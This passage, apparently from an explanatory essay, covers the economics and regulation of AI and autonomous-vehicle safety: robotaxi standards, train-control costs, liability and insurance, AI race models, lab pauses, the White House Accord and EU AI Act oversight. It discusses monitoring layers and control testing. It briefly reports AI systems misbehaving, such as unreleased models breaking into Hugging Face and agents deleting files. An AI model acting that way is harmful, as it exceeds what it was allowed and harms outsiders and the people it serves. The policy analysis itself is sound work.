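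Few people would call that a success, but the example suggests a simple remedy, which is to make the cars slow down near schools. It is a strong argument for looking at who gets hurt and fixing the pattern. It is a weaker argument for keeping the cars off the road if no fix is available, because the ban would then lead to 30,000 more deaths a year.

Some harms don't appear in crash statistics. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven of these incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergencies. Nobody proved that the incidents injured anyone, but a robotaxi that delays a fire engine can make a fire worse without appearing in any crash report. Robotaxis may also attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer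 than cars. Deaths could then rise even if each robotaxi were somewhat safer than a human driver.

A final objection is that early deployment exposes people today to risks so that the cars will be safer for others later. This objection is strongest when the cars are still worse than human drivers. Under RAND's 10% rule, people on the road today also gain on average, although some groups could lose.

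Koopman proposes several minimum standards, all of which a car must meet. It must be no more dangerous overall than a human driver, must not put any identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and must obey the traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to. This prevents a company from justifying additional pedestrian deaths by the number of passengers saved. But since failing any one standard is enough to block a car, a regulator who adds too many may block one that would save lives. A practical compromise is to let a car that fails one standard operate where the failure doesn't matter, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways only.

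### When Congress overrode the calculation

*Positive train control* tracks a train's position and speed, and brakes automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a stretch of track where people are working. In September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

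Congress took only weeks to pass a law requiring positive train control. The law covered tracks that carry passengers or highly toxic freight and set a deadline of December 31, 2015, according to BLET (2010), a train drivers' union whose president welcomed the requirement. Accident investigators had wanted such a system for decades, but the congressional hearings and committee reports on the law contained no analysis of whether its benefits would justify its cost.

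The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, had to write the detailed rules, which it published in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). The agency estimated that over 20 years the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion and bring safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, depending on how heavily future money is discounted. The cost was about 20 times the benefit, so even the British rule with a multiple of ten would not have required the system.

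The railroads missed the deadline, and Congress extended it to 2018, or to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The system would have slowed the train but was not yet working on that stretch. The railroads finished installing it on about 57,500 miles of track in December 2020, after spending more than $10 billion.

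The rush to meet the deadline also affected which system railroads bought. A more advanced version would have let them run more trains and use less fuel. *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) reports that no US railroad was installing that version, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. With a later deadline, railroads might have installed a system that recovered more of its cost.

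Federal accident investigators have counted about 300 deaths over half a century that positive train control could have prevented, or about six a year. If preventing one death is valued at $14.2 million, preventing six a year is worth about $85 million annually, or $1.7 billion over 20 years. Preventing injuries and damage to trains adds to that, but probably not enough to cover the system's cost.

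Congress's best defence is that past accidents may not show how bad the worst one could be. A collision that released chlorine in a city could kill far more people than any accident in the record. At $14.2 million per death, the system would have to prevent about 880 additional deaths over 20 years to close a gap of $12.5 billion. It could do so, but lawmakers should have said they were paying for protection against a disaster and asked whether rerouting toxic cargo would provide it more cheaply.

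Private freight railroads paid most of the money and might otherwise have given it to their shareholders, so it would not necessarily have saved hundreds of people elsewhere. The loss is clearer for publicly funded commuter lines, which could have spent their share on level crossings or more frequent trains.

### What people accept

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from people's existing behavior how much risk they accept. He compared deaths from activities such as skiing and flying private aircraft with deaths from risks that people don't choose, such as those of electric power. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as imposed ones that bring the same benefit.

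The exact figure is doubtful. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that Starr's method assumes society has already found a good balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't afford to avoid it. But the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk still matters for robotaxis, since passengers choose to ride in them and pedestrians don't choose to be exposed to them.

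Surveys avoid Starr's assumption by asking people directly. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, questioned 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent later used the same method in South Korea. Some participants judged risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from human drivers, and others judged them from self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the death rates that equal shares of each group would accept. They found that self-driving cars had to be about 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea. For injuries, the figures were 2.4 and 4.0.

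Waymo's reported record on injuries would already meet that standard, since 82% fewer injury crashes means the cars are between five and six times as safe. Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that Liu's team also set a much stricter standard, under which the risk would be broadly acceptable if the cars were a hundred times as safe as today's roads. That is about as safe as trains and airliners.

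People don't hold existing technology to the standards they give in surveys. Half of the South Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed about an eighth as many people as it does now, but the country still allows it. Comparing the risk people say they would accept from humans with the risk they would accept from machines is therefore more useful than either figure alone.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. It asked half of them how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same about a human driver. Only 11% of the first group would ride in a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver. Both groups also estimated what share of crashes would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their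 own driving most highly wanted the self-driving taxi to be safest.

Public concern about AI goes well beyond cars. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results show that many people want more caution, but not whether they would give up quicker diagnoses or cheaper taxis to get it.

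### Bias or reasonable caution?

Some of the extra demand is clearly a mistake. Most people can't be so much safer than average that two thirds of crashes would be prevented if everyone drove like them. Shariff and colleagues also found that people were less willing to ride with a machine than with a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. In an experiment, the researchers tried to correct people's inflated view of their own driving, but this did little to lower the level of safety people demanded.

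Even people who judge their own driving accurately have reason to want a self-driving car to be more than 10% safer than the average driver. Careful drivers already crash less often than average, so they could crash more often after switching to a car that is only 10% safer. Drivers can also slow down on ice or stay home in a storm, while passengers have to trust the company's judgment.

Uncertainty justifies a further margin of safety. If a new self-driving car's true crash rate could be twice the rate measured in tests, the measured rate has to be at most half that of human drivers before a regulator can be confident that the car is no worse. The margin should shrink as evidence accumulates, just as Utah plans to reduce doctors' review of AI prescriptions in stages.

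People may also demand more safety from machines because blame is harder to assign when a machine kills someone. A court can punish a drunk driver who kills someone, but when software causes the death, the victim's family may face a company that calls the crash a rare failure in an excellent overall record. Clear liability would solve much of this problem. If people accepted more risk from machines once liability was clear, that would suggest their concern was reasonable. If they still demanded as much safety, dislike of machines would be a better explanation.

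The strongest reason for a higher standard is fairness. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the risk a car imposes on someone should depend on how vulnerable that person is, whether they chose the risk and whether they agreed to it. A child on a bicycle is vulnerable and has not agreed to the risk, so a regulator can reasonably demand more protection for the child than for the car's passenger.

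The surveys of passengers are a poor reason for a ban, because people who don't trust robotaxis can refuse to ride in them and shouldn't stop others from doing so. A rule that cars must be five times as safe would keep out cars that were only twice as safe. If those cars would otherwise have driven a tenth of American miles, about 1,850 more people would die each year at 2016 rates. A regulator should therefore set the highest standard for harm to bystanders and let passengers accept a smaller safety improvement for themselves.

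### Who decides

Regulators make most of these decisions because they have the staff to examine the evidence, but they depend heavily on the companies to supply it. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive agrees with employers, trade unions, suppliers and professionals on what counts as good practice. This gives workers some influence over the risks they face, but members of the public have much less.

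Legislatures have a better claim to decide how much a country should spend on safety, but they can decide badly under pressure, as with train control. In April 2026 the British government raised NICE's limit, which had been £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for over two decades. NICE says it is right for an elected government to set spending in a tax-funded health service. But the government announced the rise as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026) by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. Patients who may lose other care to fund these medicines are harder to identify than the patients who will receive them.

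Professional bodies know how the work is done, and Utah's medical board raised risks that the state's AI office had treated too lightly. But doctors stand to lose income if software takes over their tasks. The state should therefore listen to their evidence about patients without giving them the final decision on whether the service continues.

Citizens' juries give a small group of ordinary people time to hear experts and discuss a choice. In a 2021 paper, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues describe two such juries in England, with 18 members each, which considered whether an AI should be able to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. Most jurors preferred accuracy when the AI was diagnosing strokes or matching kidneys to patients. They put more weight on explanations in hiring and criminal justice, a distinction that a poll about whether AI is moving too fast can't reveal.

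A panel of thirty-six people can't speak for a country, and its organisers can influence the result through the experts and examples they choose. A panel works best on a specific choice with the costs laid out, such as how many of the dose safeguards in the table to pay for. A panel on a robotaxi permit should include cyclists, road workers and firefighters as well as passengers.

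## Why firms and society choose different limits

A regulator or a citizens' panel may decide that a safeguard is worth its cost, but the company that runs the AI usually has to pay for it. The company compares that cost only with its own losses, although some of the harm falls on other people.

### The checks a firm skips

In the earlier calculation, a check saves an average of r·p·L per action: its catch rate times the chance of harm times the damage. Now suppose the firm bears only a share *s* of that damage. It saves s·r·p·L and buys the check only if that exceeds the cost, while society as a whole still saves r·p·L. With the figures from the coding agent example, the gap looks like this:

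| Share of the loss the firm bears (s) | Firm buys the human check if the harm exceeds | Firm buys the automatic check if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,225 | $2.70 |
| 50% | $2,450 | $5.40 |
| 10% | $12,250 | $27 |
| 1% | $122,500 | $270 |

If a harmful action does $5,000 of damage, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss won't pay for the human check. Over a million actions a year, the check would cost about $167,000 and prevent $680,000 of damage, but only $68,000 of that damage would fall on the firm. By skipping the check, the firm gains $99,000 and other people lose $612,000.

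A firm can also check too much if the resulting delays fall on other people. When Waymo's cars waited for human confirmation during the San Francisco blackout, much of the delay fell on ambulances and buses. A law that makes a firm pay for its accidents but not for the delays it causes can therefore make the firm too cautious.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

Courts raise *s* by making firms compensate the people they harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Hand's test is close to the break-even rule. If a harmful action does $500 of damage, a court using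 the test would expect the firm to run the automatic check but wouldn't blame it for skipping the human one.

Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent losses larger than the firm's own value. A start-up worth $10 million that causes $100 million of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, however strict the law is. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a loss each year, and a safeguard costing $40,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save the owners an average of only $5,000 a year, so they don't buy it.

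Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the start-up must insure against the full $100 million, and the insurer charges $100,000 a year without the safeguard and $50,000 with it, installing the safeguard saves the firm $10,000 after the cost of the safeguard itself. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether the safeguard works. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the firm gains nothing from being careful.

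The required insurance cover is often small. The $5 million that California requires of companies testing self-driving cars is about a third of the official US value of preventing one death. Some insurers are also excluding AI risks from their policies, which leaves them no reason to inspect those risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

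Harm that is hard to trace also lowers *s*. If only one victim in five can show which system caused the damage, even a very rich firm bears only a fifth of the damage. Philadelphia's police learned where their false tip had come from only because Anthropic told them. Courts could make up for this by awarding five times the damage in the cases they see, but they would need to know how many they miss. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from December 9, 2026, instead let a court presume a product was defective if a defect seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

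Damage to a firm's reputation can raise *s* above 1, as it did for Cruise, which lost far more from broken trust than from its fine. But this happens only when customers hear about the harm and care about it. A firm that bears the whole loss can still choose badly, as Knight Capital did.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following AI regulations should not shield them from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He adds that liability isn't enough to ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, agrees with both points.

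### A race between rivals

Competition gives a firm another reason to cut safety, because a careful firm may lose the market to a careless one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this in *Racing to the Precipice* as a contest between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *q*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *q* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

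Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth q·e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by *d*, to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

q·e/μ = 1/n, or q = μ/(e·n)

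"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build advanced AI first, without knowing their own or their rivals' capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to safety precautions in deciding who wins, and *e* is how much a team minds a rival winning. If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team with four rivals probably won't win, so it risks less by cutting precautions, while the gain from cutting them stays the same.

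Better information makes things worse. Suppose every team knows every other team's capability and *e* is 1. The second-placed team gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would accept almost any risk to win. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.2, at which point the second team could draw level only by taking no precautions at all. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

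| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every row of the table, which is an argument for joint projects and shared discoveries. More rivals increase the danger in every case in the table, but not when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

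The finding about information is the least secure. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that revealing rivals' capabilities leads teams to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut more corners if they turn out to be close. Publishing test scores could therefore reduce competition in one race and intensify it in another.

Other assumptions are open to dispute. The model has a single round and a single prize, whereas AI companies compete over many releases and the runner-up can still earn a great deal. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. It also leaves out courts, regulators and buyers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) agrees that racing reduces investment in safety, but argues that pressure from all three can keep products safe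 enough for regulators and consumers to accept. Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so the model is better evidence about what makes a race more dangerous than about how dangerous the present one is.

People behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Risk attitudes alone did not explain the pattern. The pattern resembles the case in which teams know only their own capability and the weaker ones take more risks. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies, where lawyers and shareholders also influence decisions.

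*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories that also creates external harm. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each counts only its own loss, so it counts about a third of the harm from the extra danger its speed creates (*s* is about a third). The laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the others also slow down, but not to the pace the rule sets.

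Gan finds that competition for the prize matters more than the neglected harm, accounting for 65% of the difference in risk on average. But this result depends on how Gan fitted the model. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then made the prize attractive enough to explain that choice. The 75% is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, competition for the prize accounts for 44% of the difference.

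### Does safety sell?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. The evidence is mostly about hiring, and it reflects well on Anthropic, which Amodei heads. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead rival companies about how much it matters.

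Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also accepts that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom. A race to the top and a race to the bottom can happen together, and the outcome depends on which safety practices customers can see and value.

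Safety can help sell cars. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash test ratings, introduced a harder test in 2012, carmakers redesigned many models to do better. Business customers of AI companies have similar reasons to care about safety. Garner Health gave all its employees a coding agent with an automatic check switched on, and Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer back in its truck. In each case, though, the buyer or partner was protecting itself. A company that loses its own database will pay for a safer agent, but buyers may not pay extra to protect other people, such as the cyclists a taxi passes.

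A firm that sets a limit sometimes loses one customer and attracts others. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude, and within days the Claude app topped Apple's US download chart. Some people evidently approved, but publicity explains part of the rise, and free downloads bring in much less than a large government contract.

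### What the laboratories did in late 2026

Amodei's second essay also announced that Anthropic had taken a costly precaution by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei writes that no incident prompted this delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to research more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental.

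Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic's next product may arrive six weeks late while its research continues. If the new model would have earned $100 million a week more than the old one, the delay costs $600 million in sales and gives society very little extra time.

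The 14-day wait could matter more because it slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place for as long as AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model of events that have never happened, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for a much longer slowdown.

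The simplest version of the race model predicts that a company with close rivals would not wait, so Anthropic's delay is evidence against it. The delay doesn't prove that safety attracts customers, because Anthropic may have acted on principle or to avoid an expensive accident. Gan's result that one laboratory's restraint achieves little fits Lifland's estimates better than Amodei's hopes.

A law could make every American company wait, so that none fell behind the others. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei says Chinese models are usually within 6 to 12 months of American ones, which leaves room for a 60-to-90-day wait. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require an agreement with China.

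Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want to stop training new models. Employees who know the models well told Mills they fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. The most worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter, and the sources are anonymous, but they have seen models that outsiders have not.

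One proposal under debate would keep the strongest models inside the companies. The companies would give up revenue from customers but could still use the models for research, so the race could continue. An internal model can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic may hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

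### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

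The Accord had no dates until December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

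The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits could still raise *s*. If a company ignored a fault that an audit report had warned of, the report would help a victim prove negligence, but only if the victim's lawyers could obtain it.

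The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, which seems to be a serious gap based on Gan's model. Even if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

### Human supervision in EU law

The European Union has made some human supervision compulsory. Article 14 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or form part of certain medical devices. The maker must design the system so that supervisors can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse its decisions. The design must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and let them halt the system in a safe state with a stop button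 or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. Fines for breaking the Act's duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company has a reason to comply even when the harm would fall on others.

The stop function is the more useful of the last two duties because an inspector can test it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of the risks were no more careful than the rest, so awareness of automation bias may change little.

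These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The rules were delayed mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. Without them, a company might build an expensive control and then have to replace it. Several governments had also not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes, which also affected privacy law. Delay leaves people unprotected and penalises companies that prepared on time. A later start also exempts more systems, because those already on sale when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

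Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses 1,000 loans a year, and proper supervision would correct half of these mistakes at a cost of €400,000 a year. The 16-month delay saves the bank about €533,000, or €800 for each of the roughly 667 people whose refusals supervision would have corrected. Many of those people would lose more than €800, though some would get a correction anyway, because EU privacy law already gives people a right to human review of many fully automated decisions. A short delay to finish the standards is defensible, but the EU could have brought in the stop function on time, since companies don't need a long technical standard to build one.

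### Approval for every action, or proof of results?

A law can prescribe a method, such as human approval of every action, or a result. Britain's vehicle law prescribes a result by comparing vehicles with careful and competent drivers. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. This position suits its commercial interests, but its experiment with testers supports it. If a law replaced the automatic check with human approval, the share of dangerous commands that get through would rise from 11% to 86%. Requiring both would add a lot of cost and little protection.

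The best argument for precise rules is that vaguer duties are hard to enforce. An inspector can quickly check whether a log contains an approval for every action. Deciding whether people could "effectively" oversee a system takes experts on both sides and perhaps years in court. A company could put one employee in charge of a thousand decisions an hour and claim to have complied. Small companies may also prefer a precise rule because they can follow it without hiring a lawyer.

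A regulator could instead require a company's checks to catch a set share of dangerous actions. To measure that share, it could plant 200 dangerous actions among the company's ordinary work and count how many the human or software checks stop. If they stop 170, the true rate is probably between 79% and 89%, which is precise enough to tell a good system from a useless one. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, collecting 200 real cases would take about 200,000 actions. The regulator would also have to count false stops, or a company could pass by blocking nearly everything. It would need to keep changing the planted actions, because companies would otherwise train their checks to recognise them.

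This kind of test reveals little about harms that nobody has thought of, and it comes too late if a single failure would be a disaster. Requiring human approval makes more sense for a short list of actions that nobody can undo. The AI Act has such a rule for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, two trained people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, the two together miss 16%, compared with 40% for one person alone. If the second person just trusts the first, the second check adds cost without catching any more false matches.
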